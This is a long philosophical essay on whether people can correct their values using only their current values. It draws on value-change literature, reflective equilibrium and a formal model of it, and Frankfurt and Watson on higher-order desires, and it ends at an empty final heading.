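# Judging One's Values by One's Current Values, When Values Change

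## The argument that values can only be judged by current values

People's values change over a lifetime, partly through thinking. A woman whose parents taught her to prize obedience may decide at thirty that it matters very little, and may regard her new view as an improvement. Philosophers who work on ethics and on rational choice ask whether she has any right to regard it that way. To call the old value a mistake, she needs a standard for what makes a value mistaken, and that standard is itself one of her values. Like the rest of them, it came from the evolution of her species, her upbringing, and her own earlier thinking, and she may later lose it. The question is therefore how far a person can correct her values using only her values, and how much weight her judgment at one age should carry at another.

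*I was surprised to see the high number of moral realists*, a short discussion on the web forum LessWrong from the years of Barack Obama's presidency, covers most of the difficulty. It began with a post on whether evolution might have selected for a belief in moral realism, the view that some things are wrong whatever anybody thinks of them. The post's author compared making one's moral intuitions consistent to sharpening a badly pixelated photo. The picture may stop looking wrong without becoming right, and the part one works on first can affect everything that comes after. A careful person could record her starting intuitions, follow many routes to consistency in parallel, and pick the result that best matched them, but the author saw no obvious reason to give this "initial mix of evolved and encultured values" such special treatment.

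One commenter answered that the mix of values a person gets from evolution and from the people around her is "all you have to go on". Even when she rejects one of her values, she uses others from the same mix to reject it. The commenter gave the example of someone who abandons a religious faith after some thought. She is setting the value of rational thought against the value of religious belief, and she was lucky that somebody had taught her to care about rational thought enough for it to win. The commenter concluded that people can change their value systems only by reflecting on them with those same value systems. A second commenter called this technically untrue, since a parasite that alters behaviour, or a change in hormones, can alter what a person values without any reflection.

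The post's author raised a different objection, that "initial" did not pick out any particular set of values. The author's values at three years old were very different from the adult ones, and writing the post had probably changed them a little further. The author also asked where enculturation stops and moral reflection begins, and whether there is any reason to distinguish them. As a test, the author described two imaginary men, Abdul and Bruce, who each reason their way out of the morality they grew up with. The first commenter then dropped "initial" and said that when reflecting on one's values at any given moment, one "can only use one's current value system to do so". The commenter saw no perfectly clear boundary between enculturation and reflection, and generally counted any value that had gone through some reflection as safe.

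The original comment conflated claims about where values come from, what can change them, and what a person can judge them by. Only the last claim remains mostly intact after the objections, and the rewording limits it to judging by the values a person holds at the time.

### Values, beliefs and preferences

A value is something a person treats as worth pursuing or respecting for its own sake, and uses as a standard in judging options. A belief is something she takes to be true. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and it usually depends on both values and beliefs. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, which depends on how likely one thinks rain is and how much one values staying dry and walking unencumbered. If somebody who always carried an umbrella stops carrying it, her preference has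 changed, but her values may not have, because she may just have read the forecast.

Value change means a change in what a person values for its own sake, rather than in her beliefs about how to get it. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) describes someone who likes chocolates and believes that a certain yellow box contains some, so she wants the box within reach. When she learns that the box is empty, she loses interest in it but still likes chocolates as much as before.

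By this test, the lapsed believer on LessWrong is an awkward example. The post's author, who had also given up a childhood religion, treated the existence of God as a question of fact. In the post's account, prayers went unanswered, the contradiction with the author's picture of the world became hard to ignore, and the belief went. The commenter agreed that the question is factual, but thought that most people treat it as a question of value. So the case may show a person using evidence to correct a belief, then losing values that had depended on it, such as obedience to God. A clearer case would be a man who values both loyalty and fairness, notices that he has been covering for a cheating friend out of loyalty, and decides that loyalty deserves less weight than he had given it. He knew all the facts beforehand and used one value against another.

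Enculturation is acquiring values by growing up and living among people who hold them. Moral reflection is examining one's values for reasons to keep, revise or drop them. A single change in values can involve both, and the commenter's example suggests that many do, since the believer left her faith by reflecting on it with a respect for reasoning that somebody had taught her. A person's current values are all the values she holds at the moment of reflecting, including values about how to reflect, such as the believer's respect for reasoning.

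### Why values do not stay fixed

The argument depends on values changing, and Ammann's post defends the claim that they do at length. This claim is the first premise of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series about what AI systems might do to people's values, but Ammann supports it with ordinary human examples.

Ammann distinguishes value replacement, value development and value refinement. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. For example, Anna, who used to eat meat, changes her view of the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a person adds a value without losing any, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. In refinement, a person keeps a value but makes it more detailed. Clara used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later came to think that it also ruled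 out deceiving people with literally true statements.

Other lists include changes that don't fit these categories well. According to *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed the acquisition and abandonment of values more than five decades ago, along with shifts in how values are distributed among a society's members. A person can abandon a value without replacing it, simply by no longer caring about something. The glossary entry *value change* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, also covers changes in the priority people give their values in particular contexts. The man who demoted loyalty is an example. A new ranking can affect how someone judges options as much as a new value can.

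Ammann counts a case as genuine value change only if the change shows up in the person's practical reasoning and behaviour and could have gone differently. Clara, for example, might instead have refined her honesty by asking whether white lies are acceptable, or how far out of her way she must go to avoid misleading people. If only one outcome had been possible, one could say that the later value had been latent in her all along and had merely unfolded. A change in behaviour under threat does not count, because a man who obeys a gunman has kept his values and is acting against them.

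Ammann's main argument, which she calls the argument from open-endedness, is that some value change is unavoidable for creatures like us. Human beings have limited minds and do not start life with a complete picture of what the world might contain, so they run into situations that they have never considered and towards which they have no evaluative attitude. To cope, they have to form a new attitude, which changes their values. One of her illustrations is contraception. Once people had methods more reliable than the natural ones, they faced questions about sex, marriage and the position of women that the old constraints had kept from arising, and many came to see these matters differently.

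Ammann argues that a person's later values cannot all have been there from the start, as an objector might claim, because her picture of the world would already have to contain everything she will ever evaluate, which is too much for a limited mind. That seems right about specific values but is less convincing about general ones. A man who has never heard of artificial wombs may still care about the welfare of children, and may apply that concern to the technology as soon as somebody describes it to him. Ammann can answer that, by her definitions, settling on a view of artificial wombs is a refinement, and therefore a value change, if his concern for children could reasonably have led him to more than one view. But this makes her conclusion somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the argument then shows that people must sometimes go beyond what their existing values settle, not that they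 must keep acquiring new things to value for their own sake.

One reader of the post commented that polling people at various ages would resolve the question well enough. Polls would show different answers at different ages, but a different answer can come from a new belief as easily as from a new value, and a defender of fixed values would say it always comes from a new belief.

That defender can take a more systematic position, that only shallow values change while a few fundamental ones stay constant. Suppose that Garry learns to love poetry. Perhaps he has always valued only pleasure and has found another way to get it. Ammann objects that one can always invent a deeper constant value to explain any change, so the theory explains too much. Knowing that Garry pursues "pleasure" doesn't help predict whether he will come to like jazz. This is a good reason not to assume a fixed foundation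 without independent evidence, though it doesn't prove that nobody has one.

The point also matters for the theory of rational choice. In expected utility theory, the standard account, an agent ranks options by how well their likely results serve a given set of preferences. Ammann notes that under this theory, a change in the underlying values can only count as undesirable drift or a failure of rationality. If limited agents cannot get by without changing their values, then they cannot avoid doing something that counts as a fault under the best-known theory of rationality.

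### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the commenter's claim becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. To judge a value, a person needs a standard.
2. The only standards she can apply at a given time are those she holds at that time.
3. She got those standards from evolution, from her upbringing and from earlier reflection.
4. The standards that people get in these ways change over a life.
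5. So her verdict on a value can depend on when she reflects.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which can look false at first because people often apply standards they do not hold. An atheist can work out what a strict Calvinist would think of her weekend, and historians regularly make similar judgments. But working out the Calvinist's verdict is different from accepting it as a reason to spend the weekend differently. To accept it as a reason, the atheist must already give some weight to what Calvinists think, or to something in their reasoning, and that weight is part of her current values. The same is true of advice from a friend or a book.

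Premise 2 is also compatible with moral realism, because it limits what a person can use to judge values without denying that a correct standard exists. There may be a correct standard that nobody has found yet, but a person who came across it would still have to recognise it as correct, using whatever she already counted as a good reason.

The argument from open-endedness reveals a gap in this reasoning, though. If somebody faces a situation that her values do not settle, her current values are the only standards she has, but they are not enough, so whatever she concludes will go beyond them. Even at a single moment, then, it is too simple to picture a person as reading verdicts off a finished set of standards.

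Premise 3 is the least controversial, at least in outline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* starts from the observation that humans, like all other living things, evolved by natural selection, and that inquiry into morality has to take this into account. How much of anyone's particular values evolution explains is a further question. But the conclusion does not need premise 3. If an angel had given each person her standards at birth, and the standards later changed, her verdicts would still depend on when she made them. Premise 3 adds a separate worry, that the standards have a history that had nothing to do with getting values right.

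A commenter in the LessWrong thread made a similar point with a thought experiment in which someone wakes from a thousand years of cryonic sleep to find that an AI with randomly chosen values has arranged all of society for maximum suffering. The commenter asked how anyone could explain what is wrong with this result without using evolved values. Someone replied that it would be wrong only in the sense that it didn't accord with their own values, and that they saw no need to mention evolution's part in forming them. Both could be right, because the person who wakes up can condemn the society only by her own values, but she can do so without knowing or caring where they came from.

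People who believe that values have a fixed foundation would reject premise 4. If every person had one fundamental value that never changed and governed all the rest, the standard that mattered would be the same at every age, and her verdicts would differ only when her information did. Anyone who denies the conclusion on these grounds needs some evidence that such a value exists.

The conclusion is only that verdicts can vary with time. They vary only where the relevant standards do, so a woman who hates cruelty at both twenty and sixty will condemn it at both ages, however much else about her has changed. Even where verdicts vary, it does not follow that each is as good as the others. That would require a further premise, absent from the five lines above, that nothing except somebody's current approval makes one set of standards better than another.

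### What changes values and what justifies a change

The second commenter's parasite example refutes the claim that only values change values, as do drugs, head injuries and memory loss. The same discussion includes gentler counterexamples. People travel, make new friends, read books and change religion, all of which are likely to change what they value, often in ways they could not have predicted, and they seldom take precautions. The causes of value change that IPBES lists include schooling, pressure to conform to a group, personal shocks, natural disasters and pandemics. A few of these work partly by giving people reasons, but most can change values without doing so.

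None of this affects premise 2, which concerns what a person can appeal to when she asks whether a value is justified. She cannot appeal to a parasite. Suppose a drug makes a man indifferent to his children. The drug caused the change but is not a reason for it. If he now asks whether his indifference is good, he has to answer by the values he has after taking the drug.

The post's author half-seriously offered another counterexample: a person could generate values at random. Somebody asked why anyone would do that if their existing values did not recommend it. The author replied that no one would, and that the suggestion only answered the factual reading of "all you have to go on". It does answer that reading, since rolling a die, for example, could give a person values that did not come from evolution or upbringing. But rolling a die is not a way of judging anything, and the decision to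 roll it, or to live by the result, would again rest on the values the person already had.

Separating causes from reasons answers the parasite example, but it also makes the problem worse. If only reflection could change values, a person would have approved each change by the standards she held before it. In fact some changes come from illness, accidents and the company she happened to keep, and after each of them she reflects with the values it left her. The man on the drug may well decide that his old devotion to his children took up a great deal of his time, and be glad to have lost it.

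### Three questions that follow

If people can only judge their values by their current values, it is unclear whether reflection can correct those values. Beliefs raise a similar problem, since people can only assess a belief by using other beliefs, yet few conclude that they never learn anything. But believers also make observations that they did not choose and may not like, as when their prayers go unanswered. It is unclear what could correct values in this way. The most common answer is that a person's values can check one another, as in reflective equilibrium, a state in which she has adjusted her particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. A critic could reply that values can fit together and still be mistaken, just as a picture can be consistent and still be of the wrong thing.

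Another question is which values should count when a person's values at different times disagree. It comes up in work from Cardiff University about someone deciding whether to become a parent, who thinks having a child will probably change her values. She could choose by her current values or by the ones she expects to have when she lives with the result, and these may favor opposite choices. Premise 2 does not settle which she should use. She has to deliberate with her current values, but those may include respect for her future ones.

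The remaining question is whether reflection differs in kind from enculturation or is only enculturation inside one person's head. The commenter's rule, that a value is safe once its owner has reflected on it at all, is too generous, because people can find reasons for nearly anything they already feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a standing challenge to the idea of autonomous moral reflection, because emotions may cause a judgement and reasoning may rationalise it afterwards. Ammann thinks the process determines whether a change in a person's values is legitimate. Anyone who draws that line will rely on their current values to decide which features of a process matter.

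## Revising some values in the light of others

A man who tests his loyalty by his sense of fairness can then ask what justifies his sense of fairness. If he names another value, he can ask the same question about that one, and if he eventually names loyalty, he has reasoned in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this problem for beliefs of every kind. A person can avoid an endless chain of justification by treating some beliefs as needing no support from others, or by letting beliefs support one another.

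In the 1930s Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher of the Vienna Circle, compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never bring it into dry dock. They can replace any plank while standing on others, but they cannot take up all the planks at once. Neurath was writing about scientific statements, but the image fits values too. A woman can rely on her idea of fairness when she comes to doubt the value she puts on loyalty, and years later doubt that idea of fairness because she cares about somebody it has hurt.

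Judging some of one's values by others is circular, but it is still informative as long as a value can fail the test. If someone judged obedience only by asking the people she obeys what they think of it, it would nearly always pass. If she judges it by fairness, it may fail. So when obedience passes, she learns something, though only that it fits with her other values.

### How reflective equilibrium works

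The method philosophers have built on this idea began in logic. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that people justify rules of inference by adjusting rules and particular inferences to each other. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls brought the procedure into ethics to defend his theory of justice and named it reflective equilibrium (Beisbart and Brun, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, 2024).

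In Rawls's version, a person starts from her considered judgements, which are the moral judgements she makes when she knows the relevant facts, is calm, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. They can be about single cases or quite general. She then looks for principles that would explain these judgements and extend them to cases she has not thought about. The principles will probably not fit all her judgements, so she has to change a principle or a judgement and check the fit again. She has reached equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree. Any judgement can be revised, and Rawls described even his firmest convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points".

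Rawls also proposed leaving out judgements that a person makes hesitantly, which seems risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. If he may use only his confident judgements, he has to set aside the ones that might have corrected them. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter, both in general and in ethics.

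In a narrow equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her initial judgements and makes only minor corrections. Rawls described this version but didn't endorse it. In a wide equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about psychology, economics and what a person is, among other subjects. Any of these can lead her to change her judgements a great deal. Ideally she would consider every principle and every argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

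Norman Daniels, who did much to develop wide reflective equilibrium, added a condition to limit its circularity. The background theories must rest at least partly on judgements other than those that support the principle in question. Otherwise they give the principle no further support, because a person would be counting the same judgements twice.

### An example: giving up honour killing

Suppose Luca grew up in a town where people expect a family to kill a daughter who has disgraced it, and he thinks this is right. He also values evidence and fairness. When some men beat his neighbour over a theft, Luca was angry that nobody had checked whether the neighbour did it. He thinks killing someone over a rumour is wrong, and he takes it for granted that nobody should kill a girl no one suspects of anything. He has never compared these convictions.

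He looks for a principle behind his anger about the neighbour and decides that people may punish someone only for a proven wrong to somebody else, and must apply the same rule to everyone. This explains all his views except the honour rule. Under that rule, families in his town act on rumour, because by the time anyone has proof, the family has lost its good name.

So Luca amends the honour rule to require proof. That deals with the rumours, but his brother has done what the town kills daughters for, everybody knows it, and nobody has suggested killing him. If the same rule holds for everyone, Luca has to accept that his brother should be killed or give up the rule, and he cannot accept the killing. He tries arguing that the rule is different for women because a woman carries the family's honour. But he believes this only because he believes the honour rule, so by Daniels's condition it gives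 the rule no further support.

Luca has one defence of the honour rule left. He has always heard that nobody will marry a disgraced girl's sisters unless the family kills her, and if that is true, she has wronged her sisters. Then he learns that a town across the valley gave up the custom forty years ago and that people there marry much as they did before. Because he cares about evidence, he stops believing the claim about the sisters, and then he gives up the honour rule. His great-aunt's family killed her for eloping, long before he was born. He had never formed a view about this, but now he thinks they were wrong.

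Luca gave up the honour rule because of particular facts about him, and the same method could have led him to other conclusions in other circumstances. If he had been willing to see his brother die, he could have kept a version of the rule that required proof and applied to men as well. If he had learned to think of fairness as something men owe to other men, he would have seen no conflict with how the town treats its daughters. If the town across the valley had collapsed into feuds, he would have kept his main argument for the custom. And if he had grown up on admiring stories about what the family did to his great-aunt, and had many convictions of that kind, he might have found it easier to make an exception to his principle about proof than to give up the rule.

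### A formal model

The example is vague about what it means for views to fit together and what makes one revision better than another. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model that defines both precisely enough for a computer to run it.

The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences on some topic, the negation of each, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She may not accept both a sentence and its direct negation, but her commitments can contradict each other in less obvious ways, as Luca's do. Her theory is a set of principles from the same pool that must be fully consistent. Its content is everything that follows from it.

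Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven sentences, s1 to s7. These have logical relations to one another but no subject matter, so one can read them as Luca's views. The table shows what follows from each of his two competing principles.

| | Sentence | If s1 is true | If s2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | People may punish only a proven wrong to somebody else, by the same rule for everyone | true | false |
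| s2 | A family should kill a daughter when it believes she has disgraced it, and only then | false | true |
| s3 | Beating the neighbour on suspicion was wrong | true | open |
| s4 | Killing someone over a rumour is wrong | true | false |
| s5 | Killing a daughter whom nobody suspects is wrong | true | true |
| s6 | The family was right to kill the great-aunt | false | true |
| s7 | A family's good name can be worth a life | open | true |

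Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is.

Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The agent gets one penalty point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and 0.3 points for each consequence of the theory on which she has no commitment. To get the score, one divides the total by the number of sentences (seven here, counting a sentence and its negation as one), squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Because of the squaring, a single misfit lowers the score only slightly, and each further one lowers it more.

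Theories that cover a lot with few principles score high on systematicity. The score is 1 − ((p − 1)/s)², where p is the number of principles and s is the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with one principle therefore gets the full score of 1, however little it covers.

Faithfulness measures how far the agent has kept her initial commitments. She gets one penalty point for each one she has dropped or reversed, and none for adding new ones. The rest of the calculation is the same as for account.

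The overall score, which Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function, is a weighted sum of the three:

$$Z = \alpha_A \cdot \text{account} + \alpha_S \cdot \text{systematicity} + \alpha_F \cdot \text{faithfulness}$$

The weights add up to 1, and in the main examples they are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. A global optimum is a state with the highest possible score given where the agent started. If the agent's commitments in that state are also exactly what her theory implies, the state is a full reflective equilibrium.

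To get there, the agent keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory with the best score, then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the best score. She repeats these steps until neither changes anything. If two options tie, she picks one at random. The score can never fall from one step to the next, and the number of possible states is finite, so the process always stops.

Luca starts with the commitments s2, s3, s4 and s5, one of the four starting points that Beisbart and colleagues tried. He picks s1 as his theory because it entails three of his four commitments. He then adjusts his commitments to match it by giving up the honour rule, accepting s1 itself and concluding that the family was wrong to kill his great-aunt. After that nothing changes, and the result is a full equilibrium.

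One can check from the formulas why s2 lost. Either principle, with commitments to match, gets full marks for account and systematicity, so only faithfulness separates them. With s1, Luca gives up one of his initial commitments, and the total is about 0.998. With s2, he has to reverse his view about rumours and drop his view about the neighbour, and the total is about 0.992. So the honour rule loses because keeping it would cost him two convictions instead of one. If he had also started out believing s6 and s7, the best available total with s1 would be about 0.985, while s2 would still get 0.992, and he would have kept the honour rule. (Beisbart and colleagues did not run this last case, but it follows from their formulas.)

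The outcome depends on a count, which is a little disturbing. In the model, Luca's conviction about killing and his conviction about a beaten neighbour count equally. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily have given more weight to firmer commitments, but left this out to keep the model simple. The fixed pool of sentences is a more serious limitation for this question. Luca cannot amend the honour rule to require proof unless the amended rule was in the pool from the start. Nor can anyone in the model encounter a situation she has never considered, though Ammann thought limited minds could not avoid such situations.

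### How often the process finds the best state

Each step changes either the theory or the commitments, so an agent can get stuck in a state that she could only improve by changing both together. To check how often this happens, Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations on the same seven sentences with random starting commitments. Of these runs, 95% ended in a global optimum, and 75% of those (about 71% of all runs) were full equilibria. They then kept the four original starting points and varied the weights at random 500 times. Of the new runs, 88% ended in a global optimum, and 65% of those (about 57% of all runs) were full equilibria.

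These are good results for a procedure that never considers all the options together, but its steps are still far too demanding for people. An agent choosing her commitments has to compare every set that avoids direct contradictions. With seven sentences there are 2,187 such sets, and each further sentence triples the number. Goodman and Neurath had a more piecemeal process in mind, and Beisbart and colleagues suggest a possible variant in which the agent changes at most one commitment at a time.

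Three of the four starting points led to the same equilibrium, in which s1 was the only principle. One of these three contained a contradiction. Another contained a commitment, s7, which the final theory did not support and the agent dropped. So people who start with somewhat different views can end up agreeing.

The remaining starting point consisted of s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. In the example, this is someone who objects to the beating and to killing over rumours, but approves of what happened to the great-aunt and thinks that a good name can be worth a life. He accepts neither general principle. Both are equally good for him, so there are two global optima, and he reaches one of them by chance. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe step by step, the agent ends up with s2.

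### Bad starting judgements

The oldest objection to reflective equilibrium is that it can only be as good as the judgements it starts from. Richard Brandt, who wanted to test desires by exposing them to facts instead, argued that nobody had given a reason to think people's most strongly held moral beliefs are the most credible, and that the method might come to "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone whose considered judgement is that killing at random is morally required. Peter Singer argues that many ordinary judgements are emotional responses that evolved in circumstances that no longer exist. People object more to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley than to diverting the trolley so that it kills him, and Singer suspects this is only because pushing people was possible when these responses evolved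 and diverting trolleys was not.

The objection is easy to state in the model. Suppose somebody starts with the honour rule and everything that follows from it, so he accepts s2, s5, s6 and s7 and rejects s1 and s4. His theory matches his commitments exactly and has one principle, and he has given up none of his commitments. He scores a perfect 1 before he has reflected at all, and the process will never change his views.

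Beisbart and Brun answer partly by lowering expectations. Having a justified view does not guarantee having a true one, and no account of justification can turn arbitrary beliefs into sensible ones. They accept, though, that a good method should help people find and correct commitments that are unjustified by their own lights, and they think that wide equilibrium does. Their example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. A gambler could find a principle that fits this belief, but if he has good reason to accept probability theory, he has to give the belief up. They add that some starting points are so bad that the process may never reach an equilibrium, and then it justifies nothing. (This cannot happen to the perfectly consistent believer in honour killing, who is in equilibrium already, at least in the narrow sense.)

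Someone convinced by Singer's argument can likewise include it in a wide equilibrium as a background theory and discount her reaction to the footbridge case. Singer replied that a method that can accommodate any criticism is close to vacuous. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks the charge is largely correct, but points out that people using the method still may not exempt any class of judgements from testing in advance, or exclude any class from the start.

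It is less clear whether background theories could correct the believer in honour killing. Probability theory has support that does not depend on what gamblers feel. He would need a theory with similarly independent support, perhaps about what women are owed, but his upbringing may have supplied his view of that too. Beisbart and Brun concede that coherence cannot create credibility, so some commitments must be credible regardless of how well they fit with the rest. They think it plausible that people can tell reasonably well which ones these are, and say that anyone who is not a sceptic must assume something similar. But they leave it to other theories, such as those of perception, memory and intuition, to explain where this credibility comes from. Luca could go and look at the town across the valley, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for his belief in fairness. Until somebody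 supplies one, the method can correct people like Luca, who already had values that counted against the honour rule, but there is no assurance that it will correct people who had no such values.

A milder version of the objection is that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, even for people with mixed starting points. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, tested this by comparing the formal model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One finds the smallest set of axioms behind an agent's initial commitments and then fits her commitments to their consequences. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. Freivogel compared the procedures on 11,250 set-ups, looking at how far agents moved, whether they stayed inconsistent, and how simple their principles became. The model did significantly better than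 the conservative procedures with some weights, which put most of the emphasis on account and systematicity, but with others it did worse on the first two measures. How conservative the model is therefore depends on the weights, so a critic can still argue that a particular person's reflection is too conservative, even if the method in general is not.

### More than one equilibrium

If different people can follow the method properly and reach incompatible equilibria, it is unclear in what sense the method justifies either result. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 random sets of arguments over seven sentences and ran the model from two random starting points on each. A second experiment used only 30 sets of arguments but ran the model from every non-empty starting point, 2,186 for each set. The agents did not converge on a single result,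 but the process increased agreement between them. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification, but one far from "anything goes".

That finding is more encouraging about pairs of people than about whole communities. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model in which every agent is sure to reach an equilibrium, and found that it was surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. The two findings are compatible, because people's views can move closer together and still end up at many different equilibria.

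One person can also have several possible equilibria, which matters more for somebody wondering whether she has corrected her own values. Rawls admitted that the course of a person's reflection might affect where she ends up. In the formal model this happens only through ties, as with the man who could end up with either principle. Real people are much more sensitive to order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of cases affected the judgements of professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A participant in the online discussion *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* suggested that somebody might never settle, and might keep drifting between positions as she revisited old arguments. The model rules this out, but only because the starting commitments,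 the arguments and the weights stay fixed while the agent reflects.

Scanlon advises people who disagree to go back over the steps in their reasoning and find where they diverged. One of them may have started from a judgement that the other finds strange, or never considered a principle that the other did. If they find no mistake on either side, he thinks they should say that both views are justified. Beisbart and Brun agree, and compare the case to quantum mechanics, where rival solutions to the measurement problem do better by different standards and nobody has found a decisive reason to choose. They argue that every theory of justification has to allow for rival views being equally justified.

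That seems right about justification, but it is harder to accept about values, because people have to act on them. A physicist can leave the measurement problem open, but the man with two equilibria may have to decide whether to help his uncles kill his cousin. By the model's standards, either equilibrium improves on his starting point, since his views fit together better than they did. But if killing the cousin is wrong, only the equilibrium that rejects the killing has corrected a mistake.

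### Who sets the weights

The weights in the model are themselves value judgements. Giving a lot of weight to systematicity means caring more about having a simple theory than about keeping every conviction, and giving a lot to faithfulness means the reverse. These values about how to reflect are part of a person's current values, like any others.

If faithfulness counts for more than account in Luca's case, the best state available to him keeps the honour rule among his commitments, alongside a theory that contradicts it. If faithfulness counts for nothing, any theory with a single principle gets a perfect score as long as he changes all his commitments to match, so his choice among them would be arbitrary. Beisbart and Brun argue that some respect for the starting point is necessary because otherwise people could reach equilibrium by changing the subject. They don't think much is needed.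 A theory of promising, in their view, has to keep the idea that promises have some normative force, but it can revise a great deal else.

Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways to choose the weights. Certain weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium is, the right weights might depend on the topic, or each person might set her own. If people set their own, the method can describe almost anyone's change of mind, but it gives little advice and may look arbitrary. If the weights are part of the method, someone has to find out what they are, and Beisbart and colleagues suggest looking for the ones that give the most plausible results. Freivogel similarly searched for weights that would make the process end in full equilibria, and found 0.55 for account and 0.35 for systematicity, the reverse of the weights in the 2021 examples. Both procedures apply reflective equilibrium to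 itself, because they choose its standards partly by looking at the results.

A defender can say that we should expect this on Neurath's picture. The weights are planks too, and a person can examine them while relying on her convictions about particular cases. Someone who notices that her love of simple theories keeps leading her to monstrous conclusions has a reason to value simplicity less. But the model has no step in which the agent revises her weights, and Beisbart and Brun leave open whether the goals that guide the process can change during it.

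## Which of a person's current values does the judging

The man who used his sense of fairness to demote his loyalty to a cheating friend could instead have used his loyalty to judge his sense of fairness. Being fair meant giving up a friend, so he might have concluded that he cared too much about fairness. He held both values at the time, and the premise that people can judge only by their current values does not determine which of the two he should use to judge the other.

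Many philosophers hold that the values a person approves of on reflection have authority over the rest, though they disagree about where this authority comes from. The case of Huckleberry Finn in Mark Twain's novel suggests that these values may not always have such authority.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about which desires to have or act on. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be his will has a second-order volition.

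A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug to understand his patients better, even though he has no wish to take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he wants to feel the craving without acting on it.

Frankfurt's main examples are three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict wants to take it and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Frankfurt thinks this addict identifies with that desire and can meaningfully say that the craving is a force other than his own. The wanton, as Frankfurt calls the second addict, may have the same two desires but never considers which of them he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Scanlon explains that the willing addict takes the drug freely and is responsible for doing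 so, although it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on.

Frankfurt was trying to explain free will and what makes somebody a person, rather than how people correct their values. But his account suggests that the man with the cheating friend could ask which of his two desires he wants to act on. The answer would be his own, but it might not be a good one. Frankfurt says in a footnote that people may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions, and that these volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

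### Watson's objection

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a person could not be a wanton about his second-order desires too. These are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict gives none of the competing desires a special place. If the unwilling addict's desire to refrain has authority because a second-order volition supports it, we can ask what gives that volition its authority. A third- or fourth-order desire would raise the same question.

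Frankfurt had already seen this regress in 1971 and thought a person could stop it without being arbitrary. Suppose a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt thought this decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so there is no further question of whether he wants to want this. Watson replied that if a decisive commitment is only a refusal to go any higher, it is arbitrary. If it is something more, he argued, then the commitment itself stops the regress, and the orders of desire are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

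Watson thinks people usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. If someone judges that he ought to finish his work, his reasons for that judgement are also reasons to want his desire to work to prevail. That second-order volition therefore gets its authority from a judgement about what is good. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. A person may have a desire that these values don't support at all. For example, a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby doesn't see even a small benefit in doing it.

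On this view, judgement can also correct upbringing. Watson describes someone who grew up thinking that people should never divorce and who still feels an aversion to divorce, though she sees no justification for staying married. He classes the aversion with hunger and lust, as a desire that persists whatever she judges to be good. But judgement can also come from upbringing. If she had judged divorce to be wicked because everyone she grew up with did, the same upbringing would have given her a value by Watson's definition, which compares a desire with her present judgement regardless of how she formed it.

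Watson acknowledged the difficulty seven years later in his introduction to the collection. He wrote that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from infancy, might have effective second-order volitions. Frankfurt's distinctions, he said, do not deal with problems about where such attitudes come from, and he added in a footnote that the same is true of his own essay.

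Watson thinks a person can disown some of her values only from the standpoint of others that she keeps, much as the sailors on Neurath's ship can replace some planks only while standing on others. So she has to judge by some of her current values, but this does not settle which ones.

### Frankfurt's later replies

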